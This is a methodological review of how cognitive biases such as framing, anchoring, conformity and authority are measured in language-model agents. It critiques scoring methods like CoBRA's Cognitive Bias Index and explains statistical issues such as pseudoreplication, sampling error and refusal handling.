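Bini and colleagues divide each prompt into three parts. In the first, they ask the model to consider the scenarios, follow a template and "treat each scenario as completely separate from the other". The second is the template, written in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. For each scenario, it has fields for the choice, a confidence between 0 and 1, a brief explanation, and a reasoning type (A for mostly intuitive, B for mostly analytical). The third part contains the original experimental questions, each followed by a reminder of what to fill in. The researchers send every prompt to each model 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

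Bini and colleagues' published example is a pair of questions in which a person receives $1,000 or $2,000 and then chooses between a gamble and a sure amount. In both questions, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. They count B as rational both times, so a model that always answered B, whatever the question said, would get a perfect score for rationality.

Both scenarios are in one call because the same people answered both questions in the original study, according to Bini and colleagues. A language model writes in order, so it makes the second choice with the first choice and its explanation still in its context, even though it is instructed to treat the scenarios separately. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that models' earlier answers can steer their later ones, by an amount that varies between models and between system prompts (the general instructions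 that come before a conversation). This could make a model look more consistent than it would in separate calls. In the original Asian disease experiment, each student saw only one version, so matching that design takes a separate call for each version.

### Why repeated calls are not a sample of people

Bini and colleagues treat each call as an individual participant, since the same prompt can produce different answers. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) sets the number of calls in proportion to the original samples. The four studies it repeats had 8,558 participants in total, and the smallest condition in any of them had 44. It uses 44 calls for the smallest condition of each study and scales up the others, so conditions with 400 and 800 people would get 44 and 88 calls.

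When a model chooses the sure option in 72 of 100 calls with the same prompt, each call had the same chance of producing that answer. A group of students in which 72 percent choose it, by contrast, may include some who would always choose it and others who never would. More calls give a more precise figure for that model and prompt, but they don't show how much people, or other models, differ from each other.

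Lin distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse. The *unit of observation* is a single response. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as a model when comparing models or a prompt when comparing prompts. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Treating responses from one model as independent participants is *pseudoreplication*, and it makes results look more certain than they are. Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models, so their sample size for a claim about language models in general is six. Meyer and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each of their 56 models as one respondent.

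Bose tested agents for the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences, and got the opposite result. Each agent stated a preference and estimated how many would agree, and Bose compared the estimates with the actual agreement among the agents. Because the agents were all the same model, they agreed far more than people would, but their estimates stayed close to the modest majorities that are normal for people. They therefore appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Bose considers this an artifact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

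Personas make the answers more varied, but this variety comes from descriptions the researcher wrote. The researcher has to compare the answers with human data to check whether they vary in the way people's answers do.

### Reading probabilities or counting answers

If the model's option probabilities are available, one call gives the exact figure for that prompt. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate it by repeating the call. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in such an estimate, is

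standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true probability of choosing the sure option and n is the number of calls. With p = 0.5 and ten calls, this is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. If a model chooses the sure option half the time, about a third of all samples of ten calls will put the figure at 30 percent or less, or at 70 percent or more. The framing index subtracts one such estimate from another, which raises its standard error to about 0.22, or 22 points. With 100 calls per version it is 7 points.

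Averaging over many scenarios reduces this error. With ten calls for each of 100 scenarios, the sampling error of the average share falls to about 0.016. But the share for each scenario is as noisy as before, so the data can't reliably show which scenarios produce the effect. More calls don't make up for having few scenarios. If the true share varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over four of them has a standard error of at least 0.2/√4 = 0.10 as an estimate for scenarios of that kind, however many calls are made. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, notes that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

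Averaging across scenarios doesn't reduce chance differences if the researcher drops the minus signs first. A model with no framing effect might choose the sure option half the time under both wordings. With ten calls per version, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 18 points in one direction or the other. As scenarios accumulate, the average signed gap approaches zero, but the average absolute gap stays at about 18 points. Malberg and colleagues' results include a baseline that answers at random. Its average signed score is about zero, but its average absolute score is 0.54, higher than that of any real model they tested.

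Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling error, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it. The main risk is that the first-word probabilities may not match the answer the model would write, since a reply can begin with a word like "Sure" before giving a letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two disagreed in 51.4 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat on a general knowledge test. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Gemma 7B's accuracy was 30.2 percent when measured from first-word probabilities and 50.8 percent when measured from the text, while Mistral 7B's was almost the same either way. These models are small and old, but the check is easy to repeat on a new one. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample the reasoning many times.

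The two methods also measure different things unless the temperature is 1. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each option's probability and rescales the results so they sum to one. If the model has a 60 percent chance of choosing the sure option under one framing and 40 percent under the other, those chances become 69 and 31 percent, and the framing gap grows from 20 points to 38. Bini and colleagues also use a common default setting that restricts the model to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach 90 percent. If one letter has a probability of 92 percent, the other never appears. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy.

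### Refusals and unreadable answers

Finally, a program has to turn each reply into data. If a reply contains both letters or neither, Chandramouli and Gernand's program asks again. In the conditions with cards, only 18 of 8,639 runs needed a second request of any kind. Chandramouli and Gernand excluded one further run, in which GPT-4o asked for two cards that did not exist and then, when asked again, listed all seven.

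Other models fail to give a valid choice much more often. Llama 3.2 1B failed in 33 percent of Malberg and colleagues' tests, and its average bias was surprisingly low. A reader who didn't see the failure rate might think the model makes careful decisions.

An unreadable answer may mean that the model can't follow the format or that the program has a bug, whereas a refusal is a response to the content of the question. Bose's program at first recorded refusals as unreadable because it searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, while the model wrote curly ones. After fixing this, Bose found that refusals were the main result of that experiment and their frequency varied greatly between conditions.

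Readers need the refusal rate for each condition, not just the overall rate, because an index uses only the answers that remain after refusals. Suppose a model answers all 100 calls under gain wording and chooses the sure option in 70 of them. Under loss wording, it refuses 30 calls and splits the other 70 evenly between the sure option and the gamble. Among the answers, the sure option's share is 70% under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, a gap of 20 points. The gap would have been 35 points if the model had gambled in all 30 refused calls, and 5 points if it had chosen the sure option in all of them.

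Bini and colleagues reduced refusals in their forecasting and investment tasks by telling the models always to give a concrete number. This leaves fewer gaps in the data, but the results then apply to a model that has been told to answer, and people may not use it that way. Lin recommends keeping every prompt and raw reply, along with the model version and the date, so others can repeat the parsing and find mistakes like the one with the apostrophes.

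## Scoring graded answers: the Cognitive Bias Index

When an agent has to answer A or B, its score can be a difference between two percentages. Scoring graded answers such as "mostly agree" first requires a rule for turning them into numbers. The Cognitive Bias Index (CBI), part of the CoBRA toolkit, is one such rule, and it puts the strength of a bias on a scale from 0 to 4.

Liu and colleagues use the index to set an agent's bias as well as to measure it. A researcher who wants a simulated person with a moderate framing effect can request a score of 2.6, and CoBRA then adjusts and remeasures the agent until its score is close to 2.6. The paper received a Best Paper Award at CHI 2026, a major conference on human-computer interaction, according to UC San Diego Design Lab's *Faculty & Research Highlights, Spring 2026* (2026).

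### Calculating the score

Every CoBRA prompt ends with five answers, which Liu and colleagues rank from most to least biased. The most biased answer is worth 4 points, and the others are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. For an experiment with n prompts, the score is

CBI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (5 − j) × Pᵢ(Oⱼ)

Here i is the index of the prompt, j is the rank of the answer (1 for the most biased, 5 for the least), and Pᵢ(Oⱼ) is the probability that the agent gives answer j to prompt i. The inner sum is the average number of points the agent would earn on one prompt if it answered many times. The outer sum, divided by n, averages this over the n prompts.

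Liu and colleagues give an example with two prompts. On the first, the agent's option probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, starting with the most biased answer. On the second, they are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

First prompt: (4 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.05) = 2.95

Second prompt: (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.15) + (1 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.05) = 3.00

CBI = (2.95 + 3.00)/2 = 2.975

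With open models, CoBRA reads the probability of each answer directly. With closed models, it asks each question ten times and uses the share of each answer. It also randomizes the order and labels of the five answers.

### The eight experiments

Each of CoBRA's eight experiments gets its own CBI. The prompts come from templates with blanks for details such as the claim, the role or the situation.

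| Experiment and bias | What the prompt describes | Worth 4 points | Worth 2 points | Worth 0 points | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram (authority) | An authority makes a claim and gives an argument for it | Completely agree | Neutral, need much more information | Completely disagree | 75 |
| Stanford prison (authority) | The agent has authority over a group that is causing difficulties | Enforce strict compliance | Work on a joint solution | Withdraw | 30 |
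| Asch's lines (bandwagon) | Everyone else in the room agrees with a claim | Completely agree | Neutral, need much more information | Completely disagree with the others | 15 |
| Hotel towels (bandwagon) | A situation and what most people do in it | Follow the majority | Undecided | Do something different | 15 |
| Wason's cards (confirmation) | A rule and four cards that could test it | Look only for confirmation | Look for confirmation and exceptions | Look only for exceptions | 15 |
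| Biased information (confirmation) | A controversial topic and three articles | Read only articles that support my belief | Consider both sides equally | Read only articles that challenge my belief | 15 |
| Asian disease (framing) | Two programs, one in gain wording and one in loss wording | Strongly prefer the gain wording | Slightly prefer the gain wording | See both as equivalent | 15 |
| Insurance (framing) | An everyday decision in positive and negative wording | Strongly prefer the positive wording | Slightly prefer the positive wording | See both as equivalent | 15 |

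Answers worth 3 points or 1 point fall in between. In the Milgram prompts, for example, an agent earns 3 points if it mostly agrees but would like more evidence.

The 75 Milgram prompts consist of 15 claims, each attributed to five authorities. Two of the five are individual experts, two are institutions or other abstract authorities, and one is a person who speaks for an institution, such as a government spokesperson. The 30 Stanford prompts consist of 15 pairs of roles, such as a guard with prisoners or a coach with athletes, each in two situations.

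Liu and colleagues calculate the standard error of a score from how much the score varies between prompts. In their example, a standard deviation of 0.45 across 75 prompts gives 0.45/√75, or about 0.05. But if an agent's answer depends mostly on the claim and hardly at all on who makes it, the 75 prompts provide little more information than 15 would. The standard error is then closer to 0.45/√15, or about 0.12.

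Scores for closed models also have sampling error, because each question is asked ten times and the answers vary. Liu and colleagues put this error at about 0.13 in the worst case, which they consider negligible beside a spread between prompts of 0.4 to 0.6. The error on a single prompt can be much larger. If an agent gives all five answers equally often, its average over ten calls has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45. Averaging over 15 prompts reduces this to about 0.12, and the measured spread between prompts already includes the sampling error. The overall score is therefore usable, but the score on any one prompt is too noisy to mean much.

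### What a score of 2 means

An agent that answers at random scores 2, the average of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that always gives the middle answer also scores 2, as does one that alternates between the two extremes. These agents would behave very differently in a simulation, so anyone who reports a CBI should also report how often the agent gave each answer.

The same is true of people. Lönnqvist notes that in Asch's experiment, about 75 percent of participants followed the group at least once and the rest never did, so an average describes neither kind of participant well.

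Randomizing the order of the answers also means that an agent earns 2 points on average when it picks the first answer out of habit, which pulls its score toward 2. Suppose an agent does this in 40 percent of calls, and in the rest correctly says that the two wordings of the Asian disease problem are equivalent. It scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 instead of 0, so it looks biased even though it isn't. If its other answers were all "strongly prefer", it would score 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 instead of 4 and look more moderate than it is.

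The score for an unbiased answer also differs between experiments. In the two framing experiments it is 0, because both wordings describe the same thing and a consistent agent has no reason to prefer either. In the biased information experiment it is 2, because an even-handed agent considers both sides equally. An agent that scores 2 on all three therefore has a slight preference for positive wording but no confirmation bias.

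For these experiments, a researcher could correct the scores by dividing the distance from the unbiased answer by the maximum possible distance. A CBI of 3 would become 3/4 = 0.75 for framing and (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 for biased information. Unlike the framing score, the corrected information score could be negative, for an agent that prefers articles that challenge its beliefs.

In the Milgram and Asch experiments, the unbiased answer depends on the claim. Suppose a third of the claims are forecasts, a third are open questions and a third are plainly false. An agent that ignores authorities might be neutral about the first two kinds (2 points each) and completely disagree with the third (0 points), for an average of 1.33. An agent would score 0 only if it completely disagreed with everything an authority says, which is the opposite bias.

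In a presentation of CoBRA, Liu and colleagues say they put every experiment into the same multiple-choice format so that agents' answers are directly comparable. That works for comparing two agents on the same experiment, since the prompts and the unbiased answer are the same for both, but not for comparing two biases in one agent. For example, a bandwagon score of 2.5 and a framing score of 2 don't show that an agent is more prone to following the crowd than to framing.

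It is also unclear what counts as a high score, because the paper gives no human scores on its prompts. In a demonstration with simulated social media users, Liu and colleagues describe a bandwagon score of 2.55 as low and 3.13 as high. Asch's participants allow a rough comparison. They answered wrongly 36.8 percent of the time, according to Franzen and Mader. If each wrong answer gets 4 points and each correct one gets 0, their average score is 4 × 0.368 = 1.47. By this crude conversion, they would score lower than an agent that answers at random, and much lower than CoBRA's "low" agent.

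### Authority without a comparison

In one version of Milgram's experiment, participants could choose the level of the shocks themselves. *Meta-Milgram*, which lists the results of all the versions, records that only 1 of 40 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts in this version, compared with 25 of 40 in the standard one. The comparison rules out the possibility that most participants would have given the maximum shock without orders from the experimenter.

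CoBRA's Milgram prompts have no such comparison. An agent that mostly agrees that cryptocurrencies are a scam earns 3 points whether it trusts the expert, finds the accompanying argument convincing, or already leaned that way.

A second version of each prompt, with the same claim and argument but no authority, would separate these explanations. If an agent scored 2.6 with the authority and 2.4 without it, the authority would account for only 0.2 points. The existing prompts allow a weaker comparison, because they attribute the same claim to five sources. They can show that a space agency raises an agent's score more than a lone professor does, but not how much either changes the score compared with no source.

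Other researchers have combined graded answers with a control condition. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses 30 of Malberg and colleagues' pairs of treatment and control prompts, five for each of six biases. The model answers both prompts in each pair on a 7- or 11-point scale. The score is signed so that a positive number always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people.

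Liu and colleagues define bias functionally and acknowledge that a higher authority score may come from deference to instructions, a stronger commitment to a role or something else the model has learned. Their definition is a good answer to anyone who demands a psychological mechanism. But the missing comparison is a problem even for a purely behavioral definition, because the responses alone don't show that the authority changed them.

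The problem is smaller when a researcher compares an agent with an adjusted version of itself. Both versions read the same claims, so the agent's initial opinions can't explain a change in its score. But the adjustment may have made the agent more agreeable in general, which would raise the score just as much as greater respect for authority would.

The Asch prompts have the same weakness. Asch's participants could see which line was the right length, so if they answered wrongly after the group did, that was good evidence that the group had influenced them. An agent that agrees with the others about rain in London in 2030 may be conforming, or it may have rated rain as likely without their influence.

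In the towel prompts, the answers combine what the agent does with why it does it. A guest who always reuses towels, whatever other guests do, has no option that fits. "I will follow the majority and do the same" describes the right action but the wrong reason, and it earns 4 points. The answer worth 0 points is to do something different from the majority, which this guest wouldn't do.

### Using authority in the prison prompts

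Liu and colleagues see the Stanford prompts, which put the agent in authority, as showing the same bias from the perspective of those in power. But how strict a manager is doesn't determine how much they trust experts.

The answers again include reasons. To earn 4 points, the agent has to enforce strict compliance "because I am the authority, and they must obey". No answer exactly matches an agent that would be strict for the prisoners' safety. At the other end of the scale, the agent withdraws because it believes it can't command the group. Withdrawing isn't obviously the least biased response for a teacher whose students are disrupting a lesson. The teacher might do better to require compliance while listening to the students' concerns, which earns 3 points.

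The prison prompts may still measure deference in one sense. Each prompt assigns the agent a role and says that it has authority over the group, so a strict answer may reflect obedience to the person who wrote the prompt. Liu and colleagues' remark about deference to instructions covers this possibility. But users normally want a language model to obey its prompt, and doing so is different from trusting a geophysicist who says that the Earth is flat.

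### Both wordings in one prompt

In CoBRA's version of the Asian disease problem, the agent reads both wordings of the sure outcome together and rates how strongly it prefers the gain wording. There is no gamble, so this version can't measure a shift toward risk-taking.

Seeing both wordings together makes it easier for the agent to notice that the programs are the same. It only has to subtract 200 from 600, and one of the five answers is that the programs are equivalent. Human participants also showed no framing effect in the experiment Kühberger describes, where the sure option gave both the number saved and the number who would die. A capable model could score 0 on CoBRA's version and still change its choice when it reads the two wordings in separate conversations.

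A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 of them die are the same outcome. If an agent strongly prefers the first, that single answer is enough to show a response to wording under the functional definition.

However, the wording of the example prompt partly justifies an agent's preference. It allows Mandel's "at least" reading, and the second program "will result in 400 people dying", which sounds as though the program kills them.

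None of the five answers expresses a preference for the loss wording. An agent with that preference has to say it is undecided or sees no difference, which earns 1 or 0 points, or claim the opposite preference. In their pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues used a scale from −2 to +2 that allowed preferences in both directions, and all four models leaned toward the gain wording. This may be why the final scale includes only preferences for the gain wording, though they don't say so.

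The change affects agents that can't follow the question and answer at random, as well as the few that would choose the loss wording. Random answers average 0 on the pilot's scale, which correctly indicates no overall preference. On the CBI they average 2, the same as a consistent slight preference for the gain wording, so these agents look moderately biased.

A further problem with the other framing experiment is that its example compares buying insurance with not buying it. One statement is "Buying insurance ensures you are protected against potential losses", and the other is that not buying it exposes the agent to significant risks. According to the prompt, these describe the same situation, but an agent that thinks insurance is a good idea may find the first option more appealing for that reason alone.

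If the agent instead reads the two statements as arguments for buying insurance, the scoring may be reversed. Liu and colleagues summarize the human finding this way: people are more willing to buy insurance when they hear about potential losses than when they hear about missed gains. An agent that reacted like this would find the negative statement more persuasive. The prompt asks which option is "more appealing or persuasive", but the available answers again let the agent prefer only the positive one.

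### Asking for a strategy

In the original card puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over, and only one of the 16 possible selections (including none) is right. In CoBRA's version, the agent sees the rule and the cards but chooses among five descriptions of a strategy rather than choosing cards. The descriptions range from looking only for confirmation to looking only for exceptions.

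This makes the puzzle much easier because the answers show that exceptions matter, which many people who fail the original might recognize if somebody suggested it. An agent can also describe a good strategy and then apply it badly, for instance by saying it will look for exceptions and then turning over the 4, which can't reveal one.

Even the correct strategy is hard to place on the scale. The right cards in the example are A and 7. Liu and colleagues describe the A as the most likely to confirm the rule and the 7 as critical for disproving it. On that description, an agent that chooses these cards has looked for both confirmation and exceptions, and earns 2 points. But an agent that chooses the same cards and turns over the A in case there is an odd number on the back is looking only for exceptions, and earns 0 points. Scores for the same correct answer can therefore differ by half the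 length of the scale.

The example's layout adds an unnecessary risk of confusion because the letter A stands for the first card, the letter printed on that card and the first of the five strategies. Randomizing the strategy labels may help, but asking for a selection of cards and scoring that selection would avoid the problem.

The biased information prompts are also about strategy, in this case how to choose what to read. They offer an article that supports a belief, one that challenges it and one that is neutral or unrelated, but they don't specify the agent's belief. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent agrees with the statement in the prompt, such as the claim that the death penalty deters crime. If it disagrees, the article that the template counts as supportive challenges its view. The answers refer only to "my belief", so the score doesn't show whether this has happened.

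In the original experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one on each side, and asked how convincing they were, rather than asking people to choose articles. Each group was more convinced by the study that agreed with it. An agent could read both sides equally and score a perfect 2 in CoBRA's version, yet still judge the evidence unfairly, as the people in the original experiment did.

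Liu and colleagues suggest adding behavioral measures, which would be easy to add to these two experiments. The agent could select actual cards, or rate the quality of two studies after stating its opinion on the topic.

### Two experiments as a check on each other

Using two experiments for each bias is a sensible precaution because one may not share the other's flaws. If agents with higher Milgram scores also have higher Stanford scores, both scores are more likely to reflect a general attitude to authority. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from agents they had adjusted, in which the settings that raised the score on one experiment usually raised it on the other.

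That evidence is weaker when the two experiments share a flaw. The two framing experiments offer the same five answers, almost word for word, and neither includes an answer that prefers the negative wording. Any adjustment that makes an agent more willing to say "I strongly prefer" will raise both scores, even if the agent has not become more sensitive to framing.

A more demanding test would compare scores across biases in unadjusted agents. The Milgram and Asch prompts are supposed to measure different biases, but they use the same kinds of claims (both use the flat Earth as an example) and nearly the same answers. The Stanford prompts have little in common with the Milgram prompts, though both are supposed to measure the same bias. If agents' Milgram scores followed their Asch scores more closely than their Stanford scores, the CBI would mostly be measuring how readily an agent agrees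 with a claim.

### Returning to the original designs

The formula doesn't depend on the current prompts. Liu and colleagues designed CoBRA so that researchers can add biases, experiments and prompts, or replace the five-point scale with a three- or seven-point scale. In their presentation, they invite others to contribute experiments. For example, a researcher could keep the weights, write a control version of each Milgram prompt and subtract one CBI from the other.

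The same group has since followed the original experiments more closely, beginning with HumanStudy-Bench. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by turning a study's procedure into a program that other researchers can inspect, change and run on language models.

The program for the framing experiment divides the agents into two groups and asks one group the gain question and the other the loss question. No agent sees both questions, so none can compare them and notice that the outcomes are the same. In this system, CoBRA (Cognitive Bias Regulator for Social Agents) is an optional tool for adjusting the agents before the study begins.

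To rebuild a study this faithfully, a language model first reads the published paper and drafts a description of the study, which a researcher then checks. When 12 social scientists tried this with studies they knew well, the software flagged 98 details that needed their judgment, between 4 and 15 per study. In a test with an old anchoring experiment, it couldn't read several of the anchors in the scanned paper and left them for the researcher to fill in. If it had invented them, the resulting program would still have run, but it would have tested something different from the original experiment.

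## Scoring the difference between two conditions

Most researchers ask the same question with and without the cue and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues, however, calculate the Cognitive Bias Index without a control condition.

### Differences in choice shares

The framing index, which subtracts one share from another, is the simplest score of this kind. The same subtraction works for the sunk cost effect:

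sunk cost index = share continuing when the prompt mentions earlier spending − share continuing when it does not

If an agent continues a failing project in 65 percent of calls that mention the earlier spending and 45 percent of calls that don't, the index is 20 points. The index can range from −100 to 100, and zero means no overall effect.

The control condition limits how high the score can go. If an agent continues in 95 percent of calls without the cue, the cue can raise that share by at most 5 points, so an index of 5 is the largest possible effect. For an agent that goes from 45 to 50 percent, an index of 5 is a small effect. Readers can tell these two cases apart only if the researcher reports the shares for both conditions.

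*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) instead gives AI systems pairs of software engineering dilemmas that differ only in the language meant to trigger a bias, and reports the percentage of pairs in which the decision changes. This score ignores the direction of the change. If that language changes the decision in 10 of 20 pairs, five toward the biased option and five away from it, the score is 50 percent, but the share of biased decisions is the same in both conditions.

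Some changes also happen by chance. An agent that picks an option with the same probability p in both versions will change its decision in 2p(1 − p) of the pairs. With p = 0.9, that is 18 percent of pairs, even though the cue has no effect. A researcher can measure this chance rate by running the same version twice and subtract it from the rate of change between the two versions.

### The anchoring index

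Anchoring experiments ask for a number, so the score has to relate the movement of the estimates to the size of the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the usual method in 1995. One group of people estimated a set of quantities with no anchor, and other groups then saw anchors near the 15th and 85th percentiles of the first group's estimates. The index is

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

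*Bias by Necessity* (2026) adapts 20 of their questions for language models. In one, the model estimates the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica after an anchor of either 15°F or 85°F. If a model's median estimate were 50°F after the low anchor and 64°F after the high one, the index would be (64 − 50)/(85 − 15) = 14/70 = 0.2, meaning the estimates would have moved a fifth as far as the anchors did.

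An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect on the median estimate, and a model that repeats the anchors scores 1. The index has no fixed limits, and it is negative if the estimates move away from the anchors and above 1 if they overshoot them.

A third condition without an anchor shows how much each anchor moved the estimate. If the model's median estimate without an anchor is also 50°F, the low anchor had no effect and the high anchor moved the estimate by 14 of a possible 35 degrees. The index for the high anchor alone is then 0.4.

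The index depends on several of the researcher's choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) computes it under 2,430 combinations of nine models, five questions, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor and two rules for outliers (keep or drop them). Researchers who choose different combinations can reach different conclusions, which is a reason to commit to one combination before seeing the data.

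Using medians makes the outlier rule less important. If five estimates are 48, 50, 52, 54 and 9,000, dropping the last one changes the median from 52 to 51 but the mean from about 1,841 to 51. The distance between the anchors affects the index whichever average is used. A shift of 14 degrees gives an index of 0.2 with anchors 70 degrees apart, but only 0.02 with anchors 700 degrees apart.

For quantities that could plausibly be 100 or 10,000, ratios are more informative than differences. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore computes the index for each item from the natural logarithms of the estimates and anchors. With anchors of 100 and 10,000 and median estimates of 200 and 2,000, the ordinary index is 1,800/9,900, or about 0.18. On the log scale it is ln(10)/ln(100) = 0.5, because the estimates differ by a factor of 10 and the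 anchors by a factor of 100.

The same paper presents each number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. This comparison matters because moving an estimate toward a reliable figure can be sensible. An index of 0.5 is much stronger evidence of bias when the model is told the number is random.

### Conformity beyond ordinary mistakes

In a conformity test, an agent that gives the same wrong answer as the group might have made that mistake anyway. To correct for this, the researcher also gives the agent the items without the group:

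net conformity = share giving the group's wrong answer with the group present − share giving that answer alone

If an agent gives the group's wrong answer in 20 percent of trials with the group and 8 percent of trials alone, its net conformity is 12 points. The score ranges from −100 to 100, and zero means the group made no overall difference.

This subtraction underestimates the group's influence on an agent that makes many mistakes alone, since the group can only talk it out of a correct answer if it has one. Suppose that the agent gives the group's wrong answer alone with probability e, and that the group makes it abandon any other answer with probability c. If it also keeps its own mistakes when the group shares them, it will give the wrong answer with probability w = e + (1 − e)c, so

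c = (w − e)/(1 − e)

For the agent above, c is 0.12/0.92, or 13 percent. An agent that gives the wrong answer in 40 percent of trials when alone and 52 percent with the group has the same net conformity of 12 points, but its c is 0.12/0.60, or 20 percent.

### Scores for large batteries

A battery with 30 biases needs a score that works for all of them. Malberg and colleagues use one formula throughout:

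m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|)/max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

In most tests, a₁ is the answer to the control version and a₂ is the answer to the treatment version. y₁ and y₂ are reference points, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction of the human bias. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no shift.

For an anchoring item, one could use the anchor as both reference points. If the anchor is 87 percent and the answer moves from 50 to 70, its distance from the anchor falls from 37 to 17, and the score is (37 − 17)/37 = 0.54.

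Most of the tests use a simpler form without reference points:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂)

If the bias predicts a higher answer (k = −1) and the agent's answer rises from 40 to 60 percent, the score is 20/60 = 0.33. Because the formula divides by the larger answer, a shift of the same size scores higher near the bottom of the scale. A rise from 80 to 90 percent scores 0.11, while a rise from 10 to 20 percent scores 0.5. Any rise from 0 scores 1, whether it is to 10 percent or to 100. On the 7-point scale that Malberg and colleagues use for some biases, the lowest answer is 1, so the largest possible rise, from 1 to 7, scores 6/7, or 0.86.

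Knipper and colleagues don't use a control condition. They classify each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated and compute

bias resistance = 1 − (biased answers/all answers)

Resistance ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model never gave a biased answer. If a model gives 30 biased, 50 unbiased and 20 unrelated answers, its resistance is 0.70. Excluding the unrelated answers would lower it to 50/80, or 0.63, so a model can improve its score by failing to answer the question.

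The resistance of a model that answers at random depends on how many of the options count as biased. In Knipper and colleagues' framing example, one of the two surgeons is the biased choice, so random answers give a resistance of 0.5. In their example for interpretation bias, people in a room start laughing as the model enters, and it has to call this good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random answers give 0.33. A resistance of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on the first question but clearly better than chance on the second.

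Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses paired control and treatment prompts. It measures eleven biases in eight models with its Bias Strength Index.

A more traditional way to compare different tasks is to divide the shift by the standard deviation of the answers to get an effect size, d. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for models that grade other work after seeing information about an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest shift, with grades 0.706 lower than without that information, but Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1 had the largest standardized effects, with d = −0.71 and −0.67. A model whose grades vary less gets a larger d from the same shift, so the raw shift is more useful for someone who needs to know how much a grade will change.

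A score can also have its "unbiased" point in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues measure whether a model favors the first option in a list with

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share choosing the first option − 0.5|

They intend a score of 1 to mean that position has no effect. But their questions often have more than two options, and they put the rate of choosing the first option by chance at 36.8 percent. A model that chose it at that rate would score 0.74, while one that chose it half the time, which is more often than chance, would score 1. Replacing 0.5 in the formula with the chance rate would fix the problem, though the factor of 2 would also need to change to keep scores between 0 and 1.

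### Sorting answers into categories

Bini and colleagues score each pair of answers together instead of subtracting one share from another. In their pair of gambles over $1,000 and $2,000, they count the answers as rational if the model takes the sure amount both times, human-like if it takes the sure gain but gambles over the loss, and "other" for any other combination. A model that answered at random would be rational a quarter of the time, human-like a quarter of the time and "other" half the time.

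This keeps information that a difference in shares loses. For example, two agents that each choose the sure option in 70 percent of calls for gains and 30 percent of calls for losses would both have an index of 40 points.

- The first agent switches from the sure gain to the gamble over losses in 40 percent of calls, always takes the sure option in 30 percent and always gambles in 30 percent. Its answers are 40 percent human-like, 30 percent rational and 30 percent "other".
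- The second agent makes the human-like switch in 70 percent of calls and the opposite switch in the remaining 30 percent. It is never rational.

The categories have drawbacks too. Bini and colleagues need to know the rational answer and the typical human answer to every question, while a subtraction requires neither. Their standard for a rational answer is also debatable in this example. Someone who gambles both times is consistent, and expected utility theory allows a taste for risk, but that person's answers count as "other".

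For each question, Bini and colleagues test whether more than half of a model's 100 responses are rational, and likewise for human-like responses. At 99 percent confidence, a category needs at least 63 responses to pass. A model that gave 55 rational and 45 human-like responses would pass neither test, even though it clearly mixes the two.

### One set of answers, three scores

These methods can give different results for the same answers. In the following invented example, an agent decides what percentage of the remaining budget to put into each of four struggling projects. The treatment version mentions money already spent, so an agent showing the sunk cost effect should give higher answers in that version. An answer of 50 percent or more counts as a decision to continue, and continuing in the treatment version counts as biased.

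| Project | Answer without earlier spending | Answer with earlier spending | Relative score (m) | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | No |
| Factory | 70% | 80% | 0.13 | Yes |
| Film | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | Yes |
| Bridge | 60% | 40% | −0.33 | No |

The agent continues three of the four projects without the cue and two with it. The difference in shares is 50 − 75 = −25 percentage points, the reverse of a sunk cost effect. Malberg and colleagues' score averages (1.00 + 0.13 + 0.00 − 0.33)/4 = 0.20, which suggests a modest sunk cost effect. Two of the four treatment answers are biased, so the bias resistance is 0.5, which suggests a considerable sunk cost effect.

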